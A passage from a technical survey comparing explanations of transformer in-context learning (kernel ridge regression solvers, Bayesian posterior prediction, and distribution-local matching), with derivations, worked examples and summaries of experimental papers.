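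Conjugate gradient, another standard solver, needs a number of steps proportional only to the square root of the condition number. But it calculates each step size from label-dependent sums over all the examples, so unlike Richardson iteration with a fixed step size, it is not label-linear at every step.

### A solver built from attention and feed-forward layers

Yan and colleagues prove that a standard transformer with one softmax head per layer can approximate the preconditioned iteration. Each token holds an input, its squared length, its label and its current coefficient, plus some working space. Attention performs all the computations across tokens, and the feed-forward layers do arithmetic within each token. In the table, $d_i$ is the row sum for example i and $d_*$ is the sum of the query's similarities to the context.

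| Phase | Blocks | Attention | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-in | 3 | $1/(1+d_i)$ | $1/d_i$ and $y_i/d_i$ |
| Each iteration | 2 | $-\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_j K_{ij}c_j$ | $\lambda c_i/d_i$, then the new $c_i$ |
| Read-out | 2 | $\frac{1}{1+d_*}\sum_j k(x_*,x_j)c_j$ | $1+d_*$, then the product of the two |

The read-in phase has to recover the row sums $d_i$, which softmax normally divides out. The construction adds a dummy token whose score with every example is zero. Its exponential is 1, so its attention weight from example $i$ is $a=1/(1+d_i)$, and a feed-forward layer can then calculate $a/(1-a)=1/d_i$. The read-out phase uses a similar quantity to undo the division at the query, which the plain softmax version failed to do.

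A feed-forward layer with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can compute only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot multiply two variables exactly. The construction uses the identity $ab=\frac14[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2]$ and approximates each square by a chain of short line segments. More units allow shorter segments and a smaller error.

The theorem assumes a Gaussian kernel, bounded inputs and labels, and a ridge constant λ = λ₀N for N examples, with λ₀ > 0. For L iterations the network has 2L + 5 blocks, and its prediction is within a constant times ε of the exact kernel ridge prediction if

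$$L=O\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \text{feed-forward width}=O\big(\sqrt{N/\varepsilon}\big)$$

The constant does not depend on N. The depth depends on how fast the solver converges, and the width depends on how hard the arithmetic is to approximate.

The theorem's rates can't explain why a network of realistic size, such as one with 12 layers, predicts well. One setting in the paper's experiments has 40 examples on the unit sphere, length scale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05. Matching λ to the noise variance gives λ₀ = 0.0000625. At ε = 0.01, the formula for L then gives more than 70,000 iterations, and the constant in front of ε exceeds ten million. The actual iteration does much better than this worst case because smooth functions lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

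### Running the solver for the variance

A prior-data fitted network outputs a whole distribution, so a solver for the mean is not enough. Kang and colleagues get the variance from the same recursion. For targets $b_1,\dots,b_n$ at the context inputs, each layer computes

$$u_{t+1}(x)=(1-\eta\sigma^2)\,u_t(x)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x_i,x)\,\big(b_i-u_t(x_i)\big)$$

This is Cheng and colleagues' update with an extra factor that shrinks the fit slightly at each step to account for noise. If the targets are the labels, the value at the query converges to the Gaussian process mean. If the target for each example is its similarity to the query, $k(x_i,x_*)$, it converges to the reduction in variance due to the context. In the two-point example, the targets are 0.135 and 0.607 and the reduction is 0.453, so the variance at the query falls from 1 to 0.547.

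The network runs both recursions in parallel. In the first layer, a mask lets only the query token send information, so each context token receives its similarity to the query as a second target. The mask then reverses so that only the context tokens send information. Two entries in each token store the two running fits. The shrinking step needs an extra trainable linear connection around attention, which standard transformers do not have in this form.

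Kang and colleagues' formula for the remaining error implies that, if the step size is below half the convergence limit, stopping the variance recursion early always underestimates the reduction in variance. A network that ran this algorithm with too few layers would therefore produce uncertainty estimates that are too high, which an experimenter could check.

A final feed-forward network converts the mean m and the variance τ of a new noisy label into probabilities for C bins. For a bin with midpoint ξ it approximates the score

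$$\frac{m}{\tau}\,\xi-\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\xi^2=-\frac{(\xi-m)^2}{2\tau}+\frac{m^2}{2\tau}$$

The last term is the same for every bin, so softmax removes it and leaves probabilities proportional to the normal density at the midpoints. Kang and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Up to constant factors, they prove

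$$\mathrm{TV}\;\lesssim\; e^{-(1-\rho)L}+\delta+\frac1C+\varepsilon_{\text{tail}}$$

Here L is the number of attention layers, δ is the error of the feed-forward network, and the last term is the probability that the label falls outside all the bins. The solver's error falls exponentially with depth, at a rate 1 − ρ, which equals η times the smallest eigenvalue of K + σ²I. Adding bins does not reduce the error left by a solver that has not converged.

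### Step size and context length

A trained network has one set of weights but receives contexts of many lengths, so the same step size has to work for all of them. This is difficult without normalisation. Kang and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs and either a linear or a Gaussian kernel, the largest eigenvalue of K grows in proportion to n, so the step size must shrink as 1/n.

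Repeating the two examples shows why. With one copy of each, the largest eigenvalue is 1.607 and the unnormalised iteration converges for step sizes below 1.24. With ten copies of each, every correction is added ten times, and the limit falls to 0.124. A network tuned to short contexts would overshoot further at every layer on long ones, and one tuned to long contexts would still be far from the solution at its last layer on short ones. Dividing by the row sums removes the problem, since they also grow tenfold. In general, normalisation keeps the largest eigenvalue between 1 and 1 + σ², so any step size below 2/(1 + σ²) converges for every n.

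Kang and colleagues' normalised version stores fitted values but avoids the error in the plain softmax example. At each token, it divides the shrinking term by the same total as the attention term, so the total cancels once the iteration converges. This works only if the noise variance is positive, and convergence at the query slows as the noise gets smaller.

Kang and colleagues prove that, even with normalisation, the condition number for a Gaussian kernel grows in proportion to the number of examples n, and that a depth of order n log(1/ε) is sufficient. Yan and colleagues use the same preconditioner and a similar iteration, but the depth they need does not depend on n.

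The two results differ because of λ. With many examples, the smallest eigenvalue of K is close to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of the preconditioned system is roughly λ divided by a typical row sum. If the average similarity between examples is 0.5, the row sums are about 50 with 100 examples, and λ = 1 gives an eigenvalue of about 0.02. With 10,000 examples, the row sums are about 5,000. If λ is still 1, the eigenvalue falls to 0.0002 and the solver needs about 100 times as many steps, but if λ has grown to 100, the eigenvalue is still 0.02 and the number of steps hardly changes.

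Kang and colleagues fix λ at the noise variance, while Yan and colleagues let it grow in proportion to the number of examples. The fixed version is correct for Gaussian process prediction, because collecting more data does not make each label noisier. If λ grows with the number of examples, it keeps smoothing heavily however much data arrives, so the prediction never converges to the true function. Yan and colleagues' theorem still covers the fixed-noise case at any single context length N if we set λ₀ = σ²/N, but their formula for L then also grows at least in proportion to N, so the two theorems agree.

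Neither theorem shows that a transformer must have this depth. Both concern a solver with a constant step size, but real layers can have different weights. The number of steps grows only with the square root of the condition number if the step sizes are chosen in advance by a classical method based on Chebyshev polynomials. Kang and colleagues caution that their scaling law may not apply to practical networks, which are more flexible than the construction.

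### Existence and training

The 2026 theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, as Kang and colleagues say of their own results. The existence of such weights is also weak evidence that trained transformers work this way, since other constructions make transformers compute kernel smoothing or local polynomial regression, which give different predictions on the same context.

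The constructions also differ from many trained networks. In all four papers' constructions, every example can receive information from every other example. The GPT-2-style networks that Garg and colleagues and Yan and colleagues trained pass information only forward, so the token for an early example cannot compute that example's exact coefficient, which depends on later labels.

With this restriction, the same update on the two-point example converges to −0.23 when the point at 0 comes first and to 0.14 when the point at 1 comes first. The Gaussian process predicts −0.37 in either order. A forward-only network that matches the Gaussian process in both orders cannot be running the constructed solver unchanged, even if its error falls from layer to layer as the solver's does.

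## The view that transformers approximate Bayesian prediction under any prior

The Bayesian view starts from the training loss, which depends only on a network's predictions, not on how it computes them. If the training functions come from a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the best prediction is the one kernel ridge regression gives. Under most other priors the best prediction is different, so a well-trained network should depart from kernel regression.

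### From log loss to the posterior predictive distribution

Suppose we draw a function f from a prior, then a dataset D of examples from f, a query x and its label y. The network outputs a distribution q(y | x, D), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. The expected loss is

$$\ell(q)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

The network never receives f. For someone who sees only x and D, the label's distribution under this sampling scheme is

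$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,f)\,p(f\mid D)\,df$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. We can now hold x and D fixed, average over y, and add and subtract log p:

$$\ell(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log p(y\mid x,D)]}_{\text{entropy of }p}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(y\mid x,D)}{q(y\mid x,D)}\Big]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}\Big]$$

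The entropy does not depend on the network, so minimising the expected loss means minimising the other term, the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p. Because −log is a convex function, the KL divergence is at least −log E[q/p], which is at least −log 1 = 0, and it equals zero only if q = p. The posterior predictive distribution is therefore the only minimiser of the expected loss. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives this derivation.

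No step in the argument involves kernels or transformers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) stress in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that the result defines the best function for any architecture but does not show whether a given architecture can represent or learn it.

A similar identity holds for networks that output a single number and train on squared error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected error of a prediction g into two parts. With m for the posterior mean,

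$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(m-g)^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

Training can reduce only the Bayes gap. No predictor can remove the posterior variance, which is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the context.

The two losses penalise an error in the mean differently. If p and q are normal with the same variance v, the KL divergence is (m − g)²/(2v), so the same error adds more loss when the context leaves less uncertainty about the answer. In the earlier noiseless two-point example with labels (1, 0), a network with the correct variance of 0.547 but the kernel smoother's mean of 0.18 instead of −0.37 would have an excess loss of 0.28 nats. Training on such functions therefore favours moving away from smoothing, even if the architecture makes smoothing easy.

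### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues turned the derivation into a method, the prior-data fitted network. The network is trained only on datasets sampled from a chosen prior, so that a single forward pass on a new dataset approximates Bayesian prediction under that prior. The user must be able to sample from the prior but does not need a formula for the posterior.

Their transformer represents each example as a single token, the sum of its x and y encodings, and does not encode the order of the examples. The examples attend to one another, and each query attends only to the examples. For regression, the network outputs probabilities over bins of y values, with boundaries chosen so that each bin is equally likely under the prior.

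"Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference" tested its method on a Gaussian process whose exact posterior can be computed. The process had a Gaussian kernel with length scale 0.6 and a noise variance of 0.0001, and the inputs were uniform on the unit cube. With one-dimensional inputs, the network's mean and confidence bounds were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. With five-dimensional inputs and datasets of up to 2,000 examples, its average loss came very close to that of the exact posterior, and the gap shrank as the number of training datasets grew. Because the noise was so low, a network that only smoothed the labels would be very unlikely to match the exact posterior this closely.

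In practice the kernel's settings are usually unknown, so Müller and colleagues also trained on a prior that varied them. Each function had its own length scale, output scale and noise level, drawn from gamma distributions, and the kernel belonged to the Matérn family, which produces rougher functions than the Gaussian kernel. The exact posterior predictive distribution then has no closed form, but we can still rank approximations to it by their losses. The entropy term in the derivation is the same for every method, so the difference between two methods' losses equals the difference between their average KL divergences from the exact distribution.

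On 1,000 test datasets for each dataset size, the network had a lower loss than both standard methods. One method finds the single best-fitting set of kernel settings and treats it as certain, and the network was more than 200 times faster. The other, a sampler called NUTS, averages predictions over many plausible settings, and the network was 1,000 to 8,000 times faster. A sampler gets closer to the exact answer the longer it runs, so the network's lower loss is relative to NUTS runs of practical length. Both methods adapt the kernel to the labels, so the comparison does not show how much worse one fixed kernel would have done.

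### Why an unknown kernel makes the prediction nonlinear

A Gaussian process's predictive mean is linear in the labels if the kernel is fixed, but not if the kernel is uncertain, because the labels are then also evidence about the kernel.

Suppose there are two candidate kernels with prior probabilities α₁ and α₂. Let $C_j$ be the covariance matrix of the context labels under kernel j, including noise, and let $w_j$ be the vector of weights that kernel j gives to the labels. The Bayesian mean averages the two predictions, with each kernel weighted by its posterior probability β:

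$$m(y)=\beta_1(y)\,w_1^\top y+\beta_2(y)\,w_2^\top y,\qquad \beta_j(y)\propto\alpha_j\,|C_j|^{-1/2}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 y^\top C_j^{-1}y\big)$$

To check for linearity, multiply a fixed label vector u by a number t > 0. Since the posterior probabilities sum to one,

$$\frac{m(tu)}{t}=w_2^\top u+\beta_1(tu)\,(w_1-w_2)^\top u$$

$$\beta_1(tu)=\left[1+\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}\sqrt{\frac{|C_1|}{|C_2|}}\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,u^\top\big(C_1^{-1}-C_2^{-1}\big)u\Big)\right]^{-1}$$

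If m were linear, m(tu)/t would be the same for every t. But β₁ changes with t unless the quadratic form in the exponent is zero, and this changes m(tu)/t unless $(w_1-w_2)^\top u$ is zero. If C₁ ≠ C₂ and w₁ ≠ w₂, both quantities are nonzero for almost every u, so the Bayesian mean is nonlinear in the labels.

Both conditions matter. If the two kernels differ only by a constant factor and there is no noise, they give the labels the same weights, so the mean stays linear even though the kernel is uncertain. With a single context example, two kernels of equal variance give its label the same distribution, so the label carries no information about which kernel is right.

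Suppose there are two observed points and a query, all with variance 1 and no noise. The pairwise correlations are either all 0.9 or all 0, with equal prior odds. This would happen if the three points formed an equilateral triangle and we knew the kernel was Gaussian but not whether its length scale was long or extremely short. If the correlations are 0.9, each label gets weight 0.9/1.9 = 0.474. If they are 0, the labels carry no information about the query, so the prediction is 0.

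With labels (1, 1), the density is proportional to exp(−1/1.9)/√0.19 = 1.355 under correlation 0.9 and to exp(−1) = 0.368 under correlation 0. The posterior probability of correlation 0.9 is therefore 1.355/1.723 = 0.787. Multiplying this probability by the prediction under that kernel, 0.947, gives 0.745. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other labels.

| Context labels | Probability of correlation 0.9 | Mean at the query | Variance at the query |
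|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.21 | 0.101 | 0.86 |
| (0, 1) | 0.21 | 0.101 | 0.86 |
| (1, 1) | 0.79 | 0.745 | 0.48 |
| (2, 2) | 0.94 | 1.778 | 0.41 |

Doubling the labels from (1, 1) to (2, 2) would double a linear prediction to 1.490, but the Bayesian mean rises to 1.778, because two large labels that agree are stronger evidence of correlation. The discrepancy is much bigger when label vectors are added together. A linear predictor that gave 0.101 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give 0.203 for (1, 1), less than a third of the Bayesian mean.

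The variance changes too. Under a single known kernel it depends only on the inputs, but here the prediction is more certain when the two labels agree than when they differ. The predictive distribution is now a mixture of two normal distributions, so it is no longer normal. A network that reproduced this table could not be running kernel ridge regression with any fixed kernel, although it might run a solver for each candidate kernel and combine the results.

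### Mixtures of function families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, tested whether trained transformers combine predictions in this way. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on a mixture of several function families for 500,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step. For such a mixture, the posterior mean is again a sum of the families' posterior means, weighted by how well each family explains the context.

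In their clearest experiment, the functions were linear with ten-dimensional inputs and no noise. The first coefficient was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard normal distribution. The exact Bayesian answer shows how far this is from ridge regression. After one example with label y, first input coordinate u and squared length s² in the other nine coordinates, the posterior mean of the first coefficient is

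$$3\tanh\!\left(\frac{3uy}{s^2}\right)$$

With u = 1 and s² = 9, doubling the label from 3 to 6 raises the estimate from 2.28 to 2.89, whereas a ridge estimate would double.

The transformer's error followed that of the exact mixture almost perfectly, whichever family the prompt came from. Panwar and colleagues recovered the linear function that the network was implicitly using by holding the context fixed, collecting predictions at 20 new inputs and solving for the coefficients. These were almost identical to the Bayesian coefficients at every context length. This is stronger evidence than a match in average error, since different predictors can have the same error. It also counts against explanations in which the network picks a family and then solves the problem within it, because the Bayesian mean gives weight to both families until the examples show which one applies.

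They also trained on sums of sine and cosine waves with normally distributed coefficients. With frequencies up to N and inputs between −L and L, such a function is a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel

$$k(x,x')=1+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{n\pi(x-x')}{L}\right)$$

One network was trained only on functions with N = 10, so it had a single kernel to learn. With two context examples, its predictions gave all ten frequencies similar weight. Another was trained on a mixture of ten families, with N from 1 to 10, so the kernel was effectively unknown. With few examples, this network favoured low frequencies. The Bayesian prediction does too, because frequency 1 occurs in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one. When the researchers made high frequencies more common in training, the network favoured those instead. The apparent preference for smooth functions therefore came from the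 training prior, not the transformer.

Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on mixtures of function families, including small neural networks and decision trees, performed about as well on each family as transformers trained on that family alone. This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian view because they had no exact posterior to compare with.

*Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator on the task of estimating many quantities that share an unknown prior. The researchers drew this prior from a list of 2, 5 or 10 candidates, few enough to compute the exact estimator. They kept only lists on which that estimator still made substantial errors, because on the others every good method would have been close to the truth and agreement with the Bayesian estimator would have meant little. The transformer's distance from the exact estimator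 was small relative to those errors.

These tests all examine one prediction at a time, so they can't determine how the errors at two queries are related, which a Gaussian process also specifies. The derivation extends to a network that outputs a distribution over the function's hidden parameters. If the parameters replace y as the target, their full posterior minimises the loss. Wakayama and Suzuki credit Reuter and colleagues (2025) with experimental evidence that transformers can perform full posterior inference in context.

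### Tasks without a kernel

If the Bayesian view is right, the match should also hold on tasks unrelated to kernels. Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks, three of them discrete. In one, the network had to learn a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols from examples. After k − 1 pairs, the exact posterior is uniform over the 21 − k outputs not yet seen. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, so the network could not have memorised them. The entropy of its predictions was within 0.003 bits of the exact value on average, and the KL divergence on inputs that had not yet appeared was 0.0008 nats. In the second discrete task, tracking the hidden state of a random process, the entropy error was below 0.0001 bits. In the third, the transformer retrieved the partner of a given symbol without error.

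The remaining task was Bayesian linear regression with three-dimensional inputs, six context examples and a noise variance of 0.25. A four-layer transformer reached a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact predictive distribution. If both distributions were normal and differed only in their means, the means would be about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The network is close to Bayesian here, but the paper's description of its transformers as performing exact inference fits the discrete tasks much better. This task also cannot distinguish the Bayesian view from kernel ridge regression, because the prior was a fixed Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

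Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences of coin flips and on Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They drew new probabilities for every sequence, so only the family and the prior stayed the same. They trained one transformer on coins whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins whose chance was uniform between 0 and 1. On sequences with a chance of 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer saved 2.293 bits over 256 predictions relative to the second, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors.

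Feder and Urbanke also used the Bayesian predictor to forecast the transformer's mistakes. In one family, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair, and the two members of the pair followed independent chains. After training, they shuffled the symbols' labels, which destroyed the independence. A Bayesian predictor that still assumed independence would keep losing about 2.24 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor lost 2.299 bits and the transformer lost 2.309.

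In another test, Feder and Urbanke replaced the transition probabilities of one or both chains partway through the sequence. For a Bayesian predictor, replacing both should add twice as much loss as replacing one. That implied an extra loss of 0.345 bits for two replacements, and they measured 0.350. Any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would show this doubling, so it is evidence that the network had learned that the chains are independent, not specifically that it was Bayesian. The shuffled-label test is stronger evidence of Bayesian prediction, because the network's loss was about as high as that of the Bayesian predictor with the training prior. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching losses do not establish that a network computes a posterior.

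### Finite networks and finite training

The derivation identifies the best of all possible predictors. Nagler (2023) objects in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that a real network has a limited number of weights and limited training. Usually no setting of the weights reproduces the posterior predictive distribution exactly, and the training of large networks never reaches the optimum of the objective.

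The objection is correct about the derivation, and experiments support it. In the regression task of Agarwal and colleagues, a feed-forward network with about as many weights as the transformer was trained on the same loss, with the same minimiser, but ended up 0.22 nats from the exact answer, compared with 0.034 for the transformer. The training objective alone therefore cannot explain why transformers come close to the exact answer.

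However, when the exact posterior is available, the derivation lets us measure how far a finite network is from the Bayesian predictor, instead of assuming that it has reached the limit. The network's excess loss over that predictor equals its average KL divergence from it. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL divergence of 0.034 nats limits the average total variation distance to 0.13. These averages are over the training distribution, so the distance can still be much larger for an individual context.

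Such checks show that size and training matter. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on a version of the paired-symbol task in which the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol relative to a predictor that knew the true probabilities. This was close to the 0.124 bits lost by a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks lost 0.040 bits, nearly matching the 0.038 bits lost by the full Bayesian predictor. The larger networks also had more training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from depth.

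A network too small to represent the Bayesian solution should learn the best approximation it can. Panwar and colleagues suggest that this is why shallow transformers, such as the one-layer linear-attention networks described earlier, resemble gradient descent on linear regression. They hypothesize that a few gradient steps are the best approximation to Bayesian prediction that such a network can compute, and that deeper networks get closer to the exact answer. The solver view and the Bayesian view would then be compatible, because the prior would determine the target and the architecture would limit how closely the network can approximate it. For a fixed Gaussian process, Kang and colleagues' construction shows that a large enough transformer can represent the Bayesian prediction to any desired accuracy.

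Wakayama and Suzuki answer part of the objection with a bound on the Bayes gap. For N training prompts of p examples each, a network with m learned features, and inputs of dimension d, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Bayes gap}\;\lesssim\; m^{-2\alpha/(d+1)}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N$$

where α measures smoothness. The first term is the error from the network's limited size, and the other two come from limited training data. The bound is weak in high dimensions. With α = 1 and 20-dimensional inputs, halving the first term takes about 1,450 times as many features. It also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training prompts, so it covers finite data but not imperfect optimisation.

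The transformer in this theorem gives every example the same attention weight. It averages learned features of the pairs (x, y) and passes the average, together with the query, to a feed-forward network. With enough features and data, the output approaches the Bayesian mean, including the mean of a suitable Gaussian process, even though attention never compares inputs. Agreement with Gaussian process prediction is therefore not evidence that attention weights act as a kernel.

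Equal weighting works because the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The exact posterior therefore does not depend on order, but the predictions of a GPT-2-style network can. Panwar and colleagues found that reordering the examples did not change their network's performance on linear regression. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore order on that task, although individual predictions could have changed while the average error stayed the same. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) treats order effects in real transformers as departures from the Bayesian ideal.

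The expected loss averages only over contexts that the training prior generates, so other contexts have no effect on the minimiser. More capacity and training do not remove this limit of the argument. Nagler applies it to context length and sees no reason to expect a model to behave like the posterior at lengths absent from training. TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables, was trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 examples, yet its predictions keep improving on larger ones. Nagler attributes the improvement to each example having less influence on the output as the dataset grows, which reduces the random variation in the predictions whether or not they follow any posterior.

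## The view that the match holds only near the training distribution

Most of the evidence that transformers match a kernel method comes from test prompts drawn from the networks' training distribution. According to the local-match view, the match appears because the prompts come from that distribution. The training loss depends only on outputs for sampled tasks, so a computation that is correct on those tasks and wrong elsewhere has the same loss as a general algorithm.

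### Failures outside the training range

The most striking evidence for this view comes from Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless linear problems with 20 examples and five unknown coefficients, then tested it with coefficients, and therefore labels, ten times larger. The network's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. Kernel ridge regression's predictions are linear in the labels, so the same change would raise its squared error by a factor of only 100.

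Adding layers also helped less than it should if the transformer were running an iterative solver. Precision at first improved faster with depth than gradient descent improves with steps, but going from 32 to 64 layers made little difference. The squared error levelled off around 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent reached an error nearly a million times smaller. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to multiplication. They prove that a single softmax attention head cannot square a number exactly for all inputs, and their eight-layer transformers learned to multiply only to an error of about 10⁻⁶.

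This is evidence against a general-purpose solver, but less clearly against the solver that Yan and colleagues construct. Their solver approximates multiplication with line segments over a bounded range, so it would also fail on labels far outside that range. A network could run a real iterative method inside its training range and still fail this test.

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the type of function instead. When given examples of a function unlike those in training, their GPT-2 model behaved as if it were fitting a function from the training class to the context.

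### A finite pool of tasks

In these experiments, the training distribution contains unlimited tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the tasks to a fixed pool of T linear functions, so that memorising the pool and learning regression would give different predictions. They drew each function's coefficients from a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions. Each training prompt used one function from the pool, with new inputs, new noise of variance σ² = 0.25 and up to 16 examples.

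Two exact predictors serve as references. The Bayesian predictor for the pool averages the T vectors, weighted by how well each fits the context. The other is ridge regression, which is the Gaussian process mean for a linear kernel and the best predictor for new vectors from the normal distribution:

$$\hat w_{\text{pool}}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,e^{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_t^\top x_j)^2}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_t^\top x_j)^2}},\qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

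Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the pool contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the true slope is 3. After one noiseless example at x = 1, the pool predictor estimates a slope of 1.00 and ridge regression estimates 2.40. After 16 such examples, ridge regression estimates 2.95, but the pool predictor still estimates 1.00 because its estimate cannot fall outside the range of slopes in the pool.

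With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer closely tracked the pool predictor, doing very well on tasks in the pool and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the pool predictor on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues locate a threshold by testing how further training on the same pool of tasks changes the predictions. More training moved the predictions away from ridge regression when the pool had 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, and closer to it from 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) upward. The threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for this network, and between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for a smaller one with four layers. The threshold rose to roughly 2¹⁵ in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32, much more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space.

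The researchers replaced each vector in the pool predictor with a normal distribution around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor, so a blurred memory of the pool does not explain the result.

### Why the result is called non-Bayesian

The pool predictor minimises the expected training loss, by the squared-error version of the log-loss argument. Above the threshold, the transformer departs from this predictor, so its training loss is higher, but it predicts well on tasks outside the pool. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian". The term is relative to the training pool, since ridge regression is exact Bayesian prediction under the normal distribution that generated the pool.

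The finding is also a problem for the sceptics, because the network approached ridge regression even though the loss did not require it. Something about the architecture or the training process must therefore favour ridge regression over memorising. But when the researchers drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the networks approached the best predictor for that distribution. That predictor is not linear in the labels, so the networks do not have a built-in bias towards kernel regression.

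### Generalising first and memorising later

Below the threshold, a network can behave like ridge regression before it memorises the pool. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in two-layer networks in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. For pools of intermediate size, the error on new tasks fell and then rose again as the network specialised. They attribute this to a trade-off between loss and complexity. The network learns ridge regression early because it is simpler, and with enough training it shifts to the pool predictor, which has a lower loss.

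Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this trade-off into a formula. They model the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors, with weight p on the pool predictor. After N training steps,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{ridge}}-L_{\text{pool}})-\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{pool}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{ridge}}^{\beta}\big)$$

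L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and K is the compressed size of its code and data. The pool predictor must store all T vectors, so its K grows with T. With only three fitted constants, α, β and γ, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' linear regression predictions across many pool sizes and training lengths.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. If the learner starts with a preference for simple predictors, ridge regression can be the Bayesian choice even when its training loss is higher. This is a good account of when each behaviour appears, but it is weaker evidence about new tasks because they fitted and tested the formula on prompts from the training pool. It also uses only outputs, so it can't show how a network computes the ridge prediction.

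They also dispute that training above the threshold leads only towards ridge regression. With pools of 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster towards the pool predictor, and they expect the networks to memorise the pool eventually. These pools are smaller than either threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. In that earlier study, small networks above the threshold showed no reversal even after two million steps, so the results may not conflict.

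*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile them, using two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Past the first, memorising takes longer than generalising, so a network generalises first and may memorise later. Past the second, which probably reflects limited capacity, the network can't store and retrieve all the tasks however long it trains. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the first effect in a solvable model of documents with hidden topics. The amount of data needed for the general solution does not depend on the number of topics, so with enough topics the general solution emerges before the specialised one.

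### A kernel that compares whole prompts

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reproduced generalisation, later memorisation and the effect of pool size without a transformer. They flattened each prompt z, with its L examples and its query, into one long vector and applied kernel regression to these vectors:

$$\hat f(z)=K(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\delta I)^{-1}\,Y$$

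Here Z is the set of training prompts and Y holds their correct answers. The formula is the same as for kernel ridge regression on a context, but this kernel never compares two inputs within a prompt.

| | Kernel regression on a context | Kernel regression on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Objects compared | Two inputs, x and x′ | Two whole prompts, z and z′ |
| Labels in the formula | The context's labels | The answers to the training prompts |
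| When the equations are solved | For each new context | Once, during training |

As the number of training prompts grew, the error on pool tasks kept falling, and the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression. The theory predicts that the error on new tasks then rises to the pool predictor's error. Experiments showed this rise in networks with fixed random features, which can train on far more prompts.

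The reason is that the kernel method learns polynomials of the prompt in order of degree. At degree one, it learns the average task in the pool. At degree three, if the pool's vectors average to zero and vary equally in all directions, it learns approximately

$$\hat f(z)\approx\frac{d}{L+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\,x_i^\top x_*$$

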